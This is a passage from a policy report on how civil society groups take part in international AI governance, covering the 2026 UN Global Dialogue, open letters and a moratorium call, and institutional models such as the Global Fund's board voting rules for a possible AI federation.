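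Civil society took part before the session, during months of online, in-person and written consultations held by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent more written submissions than any other stakeholder group and that over half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), an alliance of NGOs from richer and poorer countries, sent its submission on 7 May, two months before the session. The United Nations also let stakeholders apply to co-chair the thematic discussions.

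But most of the agenda was already fixed. The General Assembly had listed the topics in its resolution of August 2025, and the co-chairs grouped them into four clusters: opportunities, gaps between countries, safety, and human rights. When the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and GNI made their submission in May (CCG and GNI 2026), they chose from the resolution's list and supported the co-chairs' draft clusters. The submission would therefore closely match the programme, but this would show only that both followed the same resolution.

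Not everyone who attended the United Nations event got to speak. The programme included government plenaries, multistakeholder exchanges and thematic discussions. States and stakeholders could speak in the thematic discussions if they had signed up in advance. Afterwards, five civil society coalitions published a joint account, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They thanked the co-chairs but complained that NGOs had few chances to talk directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. They also asked the secretariat to confirm speakers' places and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that some speakers had arrived without knowing whether or how they would speak.

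The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) is a network with 73 member organisations. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, Chima (2026) told delegates that AI governance does not start from a blank slate. Governments and civil society were "still working hard on getting digital governance right" when they came under pressure to design a new system for AI. Chima urged them to learn from older forums, such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where the two have worked together for years.

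The keynote came in the last working session, a 90-minute plenary just before the closing ceremony, so it was too late to affect the discussions in Geneva. It could still have affected the co-chairs' summary, which they did not publish until 8 September.

### What groups asked the UN for, and what they got

The sharpest demands came from the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions that published a joint statement three days before the session. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) sets out their argument that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while poorer countries supply the minerals, energy and low-paid labour. They wanted the Dialogue to commit to five things:

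- end this extraction of resources and labour
- apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which in climate agreements means that all countries share a problem but rich ones must do more about it
- hold companies to account for harm in the data and AI industries
- design rules for data that distribute its benefits fairly between countries
- invest in publicly owned computing power for the whole world

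Both coalitions also contributed to the joint account, which the five coalitions published on 31 July while the co-chairs were still working on the summary. It lists sentences and subjects that the coalitions wanted in the summary, so it is unusually easy to compare with the final version.

The summary is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging, which form the core of the summary. The table compares the main requests with those four areas.

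| What the groups asked for | What the four areas of agreement contain |
|---|---|
| Help for countries to develop and govern AI, beyond access to it | Yes, in similar terms |
| A role for civil society alongside governments | A general call for multistakeholder engagement |
| Human rights as the basis of AI governance | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", with special mention of children |
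| Global public computing power | Computing gaps, investment and access to technology, but no shared public facility |
| Greater duties for rich countries | Closer international cooperation, with no division of duties |
| Bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring | Nothing |
| A precautionary approach as the starting point for all AI | Nothing |
| Recognition of AI's environmental costs | Nothing specific |
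| Rules on corporate liability | Nothing |

A request missing from the right-hand column may still appear elsewhere in the summary as a view someone expressed. This somewhat helps a group that wants to raise the request again, but much less than listing it among the points of agreement would.

The requests that succeeded were general, and governments had already accepted most of them. The co-chairs' first area of agreement refers to the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical" implications of AI. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution had already used the same six adjectives in the same order, and it also included capacity-building. The five coalitions asked the UN to name AI's environmental footprint as well, but the co-chairs' list does not include it.

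Disagreement among governments explains some of the failures. According to EJIL: Talk!, human rights were not mentioned in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly grounded their approach in human rights law. Given these differences, the co-chairs could report agreement that human rights matter, but they could hardly have reported agreement on a list of banned uses. They could more easily have found agreement on wider access to AI, which EJIL: Talk! considers the Dialogue's best chance of producing real commitments.

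Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, and point out that the Dialogue largely ignored military uses and domestic surveillance. They also stress the absence of the United States. Without the United States there, groups with complaints about American companies were mostly addressing governments that have no authority over those companies' headquarters.

One outside contribution may have gone further than a submission. Susan Perry and Claudia Roda, professors at the American University of Paris, took part in a consultation at UNESCO in April 2026. AUP UNESCO Chair's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* credits them with helping identify the Dialogue's main topics and draft the co-chairs' summary. That summary could be the September document, in which case they helped write the official outcome, or it could be a summary of the April consultation. Successive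 drafts with named comments would settle the question.

The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation expects the session's co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priorities for AI governance, which would make the wording more important. Visas may also be a bigger obstacle in New York for groups from the Global South, many of which already struggle to attend.

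### Pressure from outside the room

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after the co-chairs published their summary, some civil society organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI rather than keep waiting for these forums. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that more than 60 organisations and experts backed the call. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian NGO that signed it, reproduces the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

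The signatories want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to begin negotiating a binding international agreement. They want companies to stop work on these models at once, and investors to stop paying for it. The moratorium would end only when five conditions were in place:

- independent experts assess advanced models before release, against international standards, and check that people can contain them and shut them down
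- companies disclose what they spend on AI development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests
- companies must prevent human rights and environmental harm, and their executives can face criminal charges if they fail
- governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it
- strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

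This goes much further than anything the groups had asked of the Dialogue, and it has a practical weakness. The call defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. A government would have to turn that definition into a test that officials could apply to a particular model, such as a limit on the computing power used to train it. The international safety standards that experts would use to assess the models also do not exist yet, so the conditions would take years to meet, though some signatories may see that delay as an advantage.

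None of the forums described here could have ordered a moratorium. Eight weeks after the call for a moratorium, the Bridgetown summit supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control but did not ask for a halt. The call may have made that milder position easier to accept, or the leaders who proposed the initiative may never have read the call.

### Four letters and few shared signatures

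The moratorium call was one of several open letters on AI in the second half of 2026. Pielemeier (2026) compared four others in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. He heads GNI, which co-leads the project behind one of those four letters, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the comparison is useful.

| Letter | Date in 2026 | Organisers | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July | Employees of frontier AI companies, with help from two non-profits | 1,386 company employees |
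| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October | Researchers at two American think tanks, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October | MAP-AI | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly outside the West |

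All four letters support independent oversight of AI, and three call for shared standards. They differ in audience and priorities. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to help gain time to deal with new risks. The MAP-AI letter addresses everyone involved and makes human rights its central concern.

Few people or organisations signed more than one letter, and the organisers worked separately at about the same time. Pielemeier sees this as a sign of poor coordination. That is probably right, but the overlap was small partly because not everyone could sign every letter. An NGO in Nairobi, for example, could not sign a letter from employees of AI companies.

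About three-quarters of the signatures on the four letters came from company employees, and the letter with the strongest representation from outside the West had the fewest signatures. Signatures are a poor measure of support, since an organisation's signature may represent thousands of people and an employee's only one. Still, a government that counted them would conclude that the main demand for oversight came from inside the industry.

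The letters come closest to one another, and to the moratorium call, on independent testing. The moratorium's supporters also want independent assessment before release. A negotiator who wanted to satisfy most of these groups could start there, but the agreement is limited. The moratorium's supporters would keep development stopped until testing was in place, while many evaluators want access to models as companies build them.

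### Why so few groups work on AI policy

The organisations in these forums are a small part of civil society. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, asked organisations whether they try to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. Only 17% said they did, about a third said they would like to, and nearly half did no such work. The respondent codes quoted by CIVICUS run up to 201, so probably about 200 or more organisations took part. Groups interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true share across civil society could be lower.

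Lack of money and expertise are the most obvious obstacles. A Ugandan organisation told CIVICUS that it lacked specialists to work on AI policy and funds to attend conferences on it. A respondent in Nigeria could not find local experts able to check a company's AI system for bias. Without evidence from such checks, the respondent said, groups "cannot credibly challenge powerful deployers".

Funders also influence what groups study. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, who works on AI in India, told CIVICUS that plenty of money is available for building safeguards or helping the government write rules, but that it disappears when a researcher asks whether the police or a welfare office should be using AI at all. If this is common, international forums will hear far more from groups that want to improve AI systems than from groups that want to keep them out of certain institutions.

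Secrecy makes the work harder. In the survey, 45% of respondents said that organisations do not reveal when and how they use AI, and 38% complained that developers do not explain how their systems work. Groups in Argentina filed freedom of information requests about a government unit that uses AI to monitor social media, and got no answer. Advocacy is also dangerous in some countries. An organisation in Afghanistan said it did no direct advocacy on AI because of security concerns and official restrictions.

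Groups that overcome all this may still find that the meeting is in English, or that they cannot afford the internet connection to join remotely. A respondent in Jordan mentioned language, and one in South Sudan mentioned connectivity.

Civil society has had clearer results at the national level. In Brazil, according to CIVICUS, groups successfully opposed a weak AI bill that industry favoured, and lawmakers took up a more comprehensive one. The new bill has not become law, and companies have increased pressure on lawmakers. But the Brazilian groups speak the lawmakers' language, can visit their offices without a visa and know which of them will vote on the bill.

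## Giving civil society a formal role

NGOs that depend on invitations can be shut out of the next meeting, as happened when the Council of Europe moved the drafting of its AI convention into a closed group. A formal role gives them a right they can insist on when a government would prefer them to leave. Existing international bodies offer several such roles, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

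| Role | What a group can do | Example | What governments can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer status | Attend, and sometimes speak | UN climate talks | Move the real bargaining to a closed room |
| Consultative status | Circulate papers, ask to speak and sometimes propose agenda items | UN Economic and Social Council | Ignore the papers, or delay a group's admission |
| Advisory chamber | Adopt joint opinions as a permanent body | African Union | Ignore the opinions |
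| Right to complain | Start an investigation of a government | Aarhus Convention | Reject the findings, or leave the treaty |
| Voting seats | Help to pass or block a decision | International Labour Organization, Global Fund | Outvote the group |

### Observers and UN consultative status

Observer status is easy to grant to many organisations. The UN climate talks had 1,490 observer organisations in 2011, as Gampfer reports in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (2013). Most were environmental groups, research institutions and business associations. That year, 70% of national delegations included someone from a civil society organisation. Delegation members can enter meetings that are closed to observers, but their role is to support their government's position.

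Consultative status adds some procedural rights. More than 6,000 NGOs hold it at the UN's Economic and Social Council. A large NGO that works on most of the Council's subjects can propose agenda items and circulate statements of up to 2,000 words. An NGO with a narrower field is limited to 500 words and cannot propose items. Both kinds of NGO can enter UN buildings and ask to speak at the Human Rights Council.

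NGOs have achieved a good deal from this position when a state took up their idea. The International Commission of Jurists and a Swiss anti-torture group drafted a treaty that would let international inspectors visit prisons. NGOs cannot submit a draft treaty to the UN themselves, so Costa Rica did so in 1980. The General Assembly adopted a much-revised version 22 years later, in 2002, and inspectors now have a right to enter places of detention in the states that have joined. An AI inspectorate would need a similar right of entry, preferably established more quickly.

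Getting the status can be harder than using it. A committee of 19 states screens the applications, and any member can delay one by asking another question. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years and received more than 100 written questions, mostly from India, before the full Council granted it the status in December 2022.

A vote can end this kind of delay, but it also encourages governments to judge a group's opinions. In June 2024 the board of the World Health Organization (WHO) admitted the Center for Reproductive Rights by 17 votes to 13 (Ravelo, 2024, *WHO board agrees to engage with reproductive rights NGO after split vote*). Opponents, mainly from the African and Eastern Mediterranean regions, argued that the group's work on abortion rights conflicted with their laws, religions and cultures. A government could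 similarly object to an NGO that investigates its police force's use of facial recognition. An AI body could avoid much of this by having an independent panel decide applications against published criteria. If the panel missed a six-month deadline, the applicant would be admitted automatically.

### The African Union's advisory chamber

The African Union (AU) has given civil society its own body, the Economic, Social and Cultural Council (ECOSOCC). Its statutes provide for 150 member organisations: two from each member state, 18 that work across a region or the whole continent, 20 that represent the African diaspora, and six nominated by the AU Commission, the Union's executive. These numbers added up to 150 when the AU had 53 member states. It now has 55, so the same formula would produce 154.

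The design has several strengths. A group from the Seychelles has the same vote as one from Nigeria, and half of the representatives must be between 18 and 35. ECOSOCC can start studies without waiting for a request. One of its ten specialist committees covers science and technology, and it could examine a draft AI rule without any change to the statutes.

But ECOSOCC can only advise, and its statutes don't require anyone to respond to its advice. It is hard to point to an AU decision that this advice changed. Its general assembly meets once every two years. AU ministers must approve its rules of procedure, and a unit of the Commission serves as its secretariat, so it relies for staff on an institution it is supposed to advise. The move from an interim assembly to an elected one took about three and a half years, from March 2005 to September 2008, instead of the planned two.

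An AI federation could fix the worst of this with little effort by promising to reply in writing to every formal opinion within, say, 60 days. Officials could still reject the advice, but they would have to give reasons.

### A right to complain about a government

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in Europe and parts of Central Asia the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court. Any member of the public, including an NGO, can complain to its compliance committee that a government has broken the convention. NGOs can nominate candidates for the committee's nine seats, though states elect the members, who serve as individuals. The committee investigates and publishes findings. The states that belong to the convention then decide whether to endorse them and what to do about any violation.

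In 2008 the environmental law group ClientEarth complained that EU rules made it almost impossible for NGOs to challenge EU decisions in court. The committee agreed in 2017. The EU would not endorse the finding at that year's meeting of the parties, and the other governments put the matter off for four years. In October 2021, 13 years after the complaint, the EU changed its law to let NGOs challenge many more decisions.

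Belarus shows the limits of a complaints procedure. In 2021 the authorities closed Ecohome, an NGO that had opposed a nuclear power plant. The other parties voted to suspend Belarus's special rights under the convention, and Belarus left in 2022. A complaints procedure works best on governments that care about their reputation or have a strong reason to stay in the convention.

This role would suit an AI body that certifies national regulators. If a regulator failed to act on a report of a dangerous AI agent, an NGO or a hospital harmed by the agent could complain to the committee about the regulator. The committee would not have to punish the company, but its finding could trigger a new audit. It would need much shorter deadlines than the Aarhus committee and would have to protect employees who supply evidence.

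Critics often point out that nobody elected the NGOs. This matters little when NGOs file complaints, because the committee judges the evidence and the complainant does not need a mandate, but it is a serious objection to giving NGOs a vote.

### Votes for workers and employers

At the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets labour standards, each member state has four delegates. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers, and each votes individually. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to be adopted.

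With 187 member states, a full conference has 748 delegates, and adopting a convention takes 499 votes if every delegate votes yes or no. Governments have 374 votes, so they cannot adopt a convention without some support from employers or workers. Workers have 187 votes, which is too few to block a convention that all the other delegates support.

In 2011 the ILO's conference adopted a convention on domestic workers, such as cleaners and nannies, by 396 votes to 16. Domestic workers' organisations had no delegates, but they campaigned through the trade unions that did. Only about 40 states have ratified the convention. A government has less to fear from an ILO vote than it would from a vote in a federation, because it can decline to ratify a convention it opposed.

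The ILO also gives employers as many votes as workers. An AI body built in the same way would probably give the employers' seats to technology companies, so developers would help write the rules that bind them. Consumer groups, patient groups and most other NGOs would have no votes, since only governments, employers and workers vote in the ILO. A worker delegate's independence also depends on that of their union. In China, for instance, the law allows only one national trade union federation, which the Communist Party leads.

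### Can three seats block the Global Fund?

The Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and NGOs help to decide how it spends the money. Under the bylaws of the Global Fund (2022), its Board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten:

- The donor group has eight representatives of donors, one of private companies and one of private foundations.
- The implementer group has seven representatives of developing countries and three of civil society: one from an NGO in a developed country, one from an NGO in a developing country, and one from an NGO who lives with HIV or comes from a community affected by tuberculosis or malaria.

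The Board tries to reach consensus. If it fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each group.

With all ten implementers present, a two-thirds majority takes seven votes. If the three civil society members vote no and all seven countries vote yes, the motion gets exactly seven votes in that group and can pass. Civil society therefore needs the help of one country to block a motion within the group. An abstention from that country is enough, because the rule counts everyone present and the motion would be one vote short.

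The result changes when countries are absent. Six members are enough to meet the group's share of the quorum. The table assumes all three civil society members attend and vote no.

| Implementers present | Votes needed | Votes available without civil society | Can the three block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | Yes |

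Each voting member can send an alternate, so two seats should rarely be empty at once. Normally, the holders of the three seats need an ally to block a motion.

Dividing the members into two groups makes it much easier for civil society to block a motion. If all 20 members voted together, a motion would need 14 votes to pass and seven members could block it, so civil society would need four allies.

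The Board can also act without a meeting by circulating a motion that passes unless enough members object. Four objections from either group normally stop it, so the three civil society members again need one ally. Stopping a motion to refuse funding takes four objections from each group, so civil society would need one ally among the implementers and four among the donors.

### What the votes have been worth

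The three civil society delegations to the Global Fund's Board coordinate before it meets. The Developed Country NGO Delegation's *BM53 Key Takeaways Statement* (2025) mentions meetings with the other two to agree on joint priorities. The delegations may also find allies easily among the countries' representatives. According to the Global Fund's *Board* page, the members for the Western Pacific and for Eastern Europe and Central Asia both work for non-profit organisations, although they represent their regions. Javier Hourcade Bellocq, the Board's Vice-Chair since October 2026, rose to the position partly through the delegation for affected communities.

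The power to block also covers appointments. The Global Fund's process for choosing an executive director ends with a yes-or-no vote that needs two-thirds of each group, so civil society and one country can together block a candidate.

The effect of the votes is harder to show. The Board makes most decisions by consensus, so a threat to block one would take effect in private and not appear in the voting record. Giving NGOs votes also doesn't guarantee a well-run board. In *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board*, which discusses plans made in 2014, Aidspan, a watchdog that followed the Fund, called the full voting role of NGOs innovative and admired but judged the Board's routine work "consistently inadequate".

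A common worry is that extra voices slow decisions down. The Global Fund's Board discussed this in July 2026, when money was short, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). Members wanted shorter agendas, fewer low-value reports and more online work. Many warned that smaller delegations would hurt the members with the least money and technical support. This is an NGO's account, but the concern is reasonable, because a small NGO, unlike a rich government, has no ministry to call when an adviser is missing.

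Long agendas and consultations take time, but emergencies can have a separate procedure. Between meetings, the Fund's Chair and Vice-Chair can jointly make urgent decisions, which they must immediately report and justify to the Board. The two posts alternate between the donor and implementer groups. If the two officers cannot agree, the Chair decides. An AI federation could let two such officers order a model suspended for a few days until the regulators can vote.

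### The same rule in an AI federation

An AI federation that copied the structure of the Global Fund's Board would have two voting groups. The first would have eight regulators from the countries with the most computing capacity, one AI company and one foundation. The second would have seven regulators chosen by the remaining countries and three civil society members: one from a rich country, one from a poorer country and one from a group that AI directly affects, such as warehouse workers or welfare claimants. A decision would need the support of two-thirds of each group.

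In a first hypothetical case, a motion would weaken an existing rule by giving regulators 30 days instead of three to report a serious incident. The first group supports it unanimously. In the second group, the civil society members and Kenya's regulator vote no. The motion gets 16 of 20 votes overall but only six in the second group, so it fails.

Now imagine a motion to suspend an AI agent that criminals are using to break into banks. The second group supports it unanimously, but four members of the first vote no. The motion again gets 16 votes and fails, so the agent stays on sale and the civil society members can do nothing to stop it.

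Blocking power protects existing rules. At the Global Fund, both donors and recipients usually want the money to reach clinics, so a group that can hold up a decision has something to bargain with. But an AI developer whose model is already on the market may be content with a deadlock, which would give such a group less to bargain with.

The federation could change the default outcome when the board cannot agree. If approval for the most capable models lapsed after a year unless the board renewed it, civil society and one regulator could take a model off the market by withholding their four votes. The states that host leading developers would almost certainly reject this. They might accept a milder version in which the same four votes could require an independent test before renewal.

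The number of seats also matters. With ten members present in the second group, four votes can block a decision, so two civil society seats would need two allies and four could block it alone. Three is a reasonable compromise, since other members would have reason to talk to the civil society representatives, who would still need one ally to block a decision.

NGOs' lack of an electoral mandate matters most in decisions about a single company. Regulators are not elected either, but in a democracy voters can remove the government that appoints them. An NGO may answer only to its donors, and it may have campaigned against the company for years. It is probably fairer to give civil society votes on standards, budgets and senior appointments, and leave penalties and suspensions to the regulators. NGOs that wanted a company investigated could still file a complaint.

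### Why organisations let NGOs in

Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, tested several explanations for why governments open international bodies to outsiders. Their data covered the formal access rules of 298 bodies within 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010, a period when access grew in every region and policy area. Three factors explained most of the differences between bodies: how much the organisation needed outside help, such as expertise or support in carrying out its programmes; how democratic its member states were; and how worried those states were about their sovereignty.

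They also found that earlier research had overestimated the influence of a new belief that outsiders ought to take part, because it had concentrated on an unrepresentative set of organisations. An NGO that lobbies an AI body by appealing to democratic principle may therefore persuade only governments that already agree with that principle. The NGO can give officials something they need by offering to test models in Swahili, or to collect reports from people whom an automated system has wrongly denied benefits.

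The results also suggest where to expect resistance. A body that inspects developers would probably be less open than one that trains officials, because governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. An organisation with many authoritarian members also has less reason to admit groups that those members try to control at home.

### Does involving NGOs raise public trust?

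Governments sometimes argue that involving NGOs makes an international body more legitimate. In survey research, this means that people believe the body uses its authority properly. The best direct evidence comes from climate policy and is mixed. Gampfer describes three online experiments with an international sample recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

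In the first, participants chose five people to represent their country at climate talks. Most picked a roughly even mix of officials and civil society representatives. The second compared a delegation of officials with one that also included an environmental NGO, a scientific institution and a business association. People rated the two delegations almost the same for transparency, representation and expertise, and somewhat distrusted the business representatives.

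The third experiment changed the delegation. Some participants first saw a mixed delegation and then learned that civil society would be excluded starting the following year. Their ratings of the talks "fell dramatically". Others first saw officials alone and then learned that civil society would join, and their ratings rose substantially. The full study, Bernauer and Gampfer's *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (2013), likewise concludes that changes to existing practice have stronger effects than the practice itself.

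So leaving NGOs out of a new AI body may do little harm to its standing with the public at first, while admitting them and later removing them may do a lot. NGOs therefore have good reason to insist that the founding text give them a role, even a modest one. But the third experiment drew attention to the change and asked for a rating immediately afterwards, whereas most people will never hear that an international body has changed its observer rules.

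In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) report a larger experiment that tested something close to NGO involvement. They surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Participants read a short statement about the UN or the International Monetary Fund, for example that it held its meetings in public, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a statement.

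| What participants learned about the organisation | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| It has good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions transparently | 0.425 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.368 |
| Its members have an equal say | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant and about half a point or less. Transparency and efficiency helped about equally. If NGO seats made an organisation more open but much slower, the public might not trust it any more than before. The experiment tested neither NGO seats nor bad news about slow decisions, so it can't settle this.

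NGOs may affect trust more through what they say in public. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's views of international organisations more than the organisations' own messages did. An NGO's praise could help an AI body a great deal, but an NGO with a seat on the body can also resign and publicly explain why.

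Surveys about AI have not tested a role for NGOs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory plans. Plans that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than plans that put innovation first. Government regulation beat self-regulation by companies, and international rules beat national ones, by only about 3 points each. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. These results modestly support an international public body but do not show who people think should sit on it.

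*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. When asked how important it was for a responsible organisation to oversee the most capable AI, 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10. That question named a non-profit as one possible overseer. But when participants were asked whom they would trust most to run such systems, the options did not include a non-profit, and the most common answer was "none of the above".

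### Choosing the representatives and paying them

Existing bodies fill civil society seats in different ways. ILO governments name the worker and employer delegates, but must do so in agreement with the most representative organisations in their country. At the AU, "competent" civil society authorities in each country organise the selection of that country's two groups. The statutes do not specify who decides which authorities are competent, so a government could easily arrange for its allies to run the process. Each group on the Global Fund's Board chooses its own representatives, and the Board may set minimum standards.

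The Global Fund's approach looks best for an AI federation. Registered NGOs could elect their representatives in an online vote, for terms of perhaps three years. The federation would publish the rules and results, and governments would have no say over individual candidates. The federation could also require representatives to publish a report after each meeting, as the Developing Country NGO Delegation did in July 2026 for groups that had not attended. These reports would show other groups what their representatives argued for and help them decide whether to replace them, though they wouldn't make NGOs elected politicians.

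In an open vote, organisations from rich countries would probably win most of the seats, because they have more staff and are better known. Reserved seats prevent this. The Global Fund limits NGOs from developed countries to one of the three civil society votes. Reserved seats can still go to the local office of an organisation based in London or Washington, so the AU requires Africans or members of the diaspora to make up at least half of a group's owners and managers. An AI federation could ask where a group's leaders live and who can dismiss them.

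Representatives also need money to attend, as the CIVICUS survey showed. ILO member states pay the travel and living costs of their worker and employer delegates, which lets them attend but leaves them dependent on their government. The AU includes ECOSOCC in its regular budget, which is safer, though AU governments could still cut ECOSOCC's funding if it displeased them.

The sums need not be large. If each of three delegations had two staff paid $80,000 a year each and sent two people to four meetings a year at $5,000 per person per trip, the total would be $600,000 a year. The federation could collect this through all its members' regular contributions and fix the amount for several years, so that nobody could cut it after a vote they disliked.

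### Keeping out front groups

Some NGOs are fronts for governments or companies. A ministry can set up a "citizens' association" to praise its policies, and an AI developer can fund a think tank that opposes regulation. Any oversight body that admits NGOs needs a way to identify these fronts.

ECOSOCC's rules are unusually strict. An organisation must have been registered for at least three years, provide independently audited accounts and disclose its funding sources for those years. It must also declare any government support. At least half of its basic resources must come from its own members.

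The last rule can exclude independent groups while admitting groups funded by industry or run by governments. A digital rights group in Ghana that gets $20,000 from members and $80,000 from foundations would fail, however independent it is. A business association that gets all its money from technology companies would pass, because the companies are its members. So would a government-run group whose members are officials paying their dues. The UN has a similar rule for consultative status, but it lets an NGO explain why it relies on other money.

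An AI federation would do better to ask where a civil society group's money comes from than how much of it the group's members provide. It could require every group to name any funder that provides more than 5% of its income, including foundations set up with money made from AI. A group that gets more than, say, 10% of its income from AI developers or from any one government could attend as an observer but not hold a civil society vote. Companies could have their own seat, as they do at the Global Fund. These percentages are a judgement, and the 10% limit would deny a vote to some honest groups, especially in countries where the government is the main source of funds.

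Somebody also has to decide which applicants meet the rules. ECOSOCC has a nine-member credentials committee, with six civil society representatives for the regions and the diaspora, one member for vulnerable groups and two from the Commission. This keeps governments from controlling the decision, but established groups may use the committee to keep out rivals. An applicant should be able to appeal to somebody independent of both governments and established groups.

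### What NGO delegates may see

A delegate cannot vote sensibly on a testing standard without knowing what the tests have found. But some results would help criminals, and others contain trade secrets. An AI federation could therefore sort its documents into three levels of access. Anyone could read a summary of each test and its result. Voting members, including those from civil society, could read full reports under a duty of confidentiality. Only technical staff with a need to know would see details that could help someone carry out an attack, such as the exact steps an agent took to break into a bank.

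Secrecy makes it harder for representatives to answer to the groups that chose them. When the Global Fund's Board met in May 2025, it restricted more sessions than usual to Board members and their alternates. The Global Fund Advocates Network warned that its report on the meeting would be less detailed than in the past (GFAN, 2025). Civil society members could still vote, but the groups they represented knew less about how they had voted. An AI federation could let its delegates reveal their votes and give their general reasons, even when the reports they considered stay secret. It could also publish those reports in full after a fixed period, once developers had fixed the weaknesses described in them.

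The federation would also have to decide who vets delegates for access to secrets. If it relied on security clearance from a delegate's own government, that government could remove a critic by refusing clearance. The federation could instead do its own vetting or accept clearance from any member state. If a delegate still failed, the groups that chose the delegate would send the alternate so the seat would not stay empty.

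## Reaching agreement across cultural differences

The regulators and civil society delegates in an AI federation could agree on who votes and who sees secret reports, but still disagree about what a single word means. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", as Spanish does with *seguridad*. An English-speaking delegate who proposes a duty to report "AI safety incidents" may be thinking of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A Chinese colleague who reads the translation could reasonably think the duty also covers a data leak. Both readings would be defensible, because all official language versions of a treaty have equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise.

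People often call such problems cultural differences, but the label covers at least three things, each with its own kind of evidence.

| What differs | Example | Where to look for evidence | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public values | People in one country mind face recognition in the street more than people in another | Opinion surveys and experiments | Room for national choices |
| Legal and political systems | One state has a central AI regulator, and another leaves AI to its health, transport and finance agencies | Laws, official documents and government statements | A common result that each state reaches in its own way |
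| Trust and understanding | Officials misread a foreign law, or read it correctly and expect the government to break it | Surveys on trust, translations and negotiators' experience | Better translation for misreadings, and checks on compliance for distrust |

### What surveys show about public values

The best-known study of moral differences over AI is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill, for example an elderly pedestrian or a child in the car. They made almost 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Most preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The visitors were volunteers, and many were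 young, male and college-educated, so they did not represent their countries well.

The experiment also shows how far public values can be from public policy. Most players, wherever they lived, would have saved the child, but in 2017 a German government commission had already rejected choosing between people based on their age.

More recently, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that, across 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Overall, almost equal numbers were excited and nervous, and many people were both. Attitudes had changed little since 2023. This apparent cultural divide is in general feelings about AI, which are a poor guide to what people think of a particular rule. For example, somebody in Jakarta who is excited about AI may still want hospitals to report its fatal mistakes.

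Trust in national regulators varies even more. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76% of Indonesians and an average of 54%. The figure for Americans doesn't show whether those who distrust their government would welcome an international regulator or want no regulator at all.

Many respondents also know little about the subject. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more concern than excitement about the use of AI, but only 14% of people in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about it, compared with around half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly.

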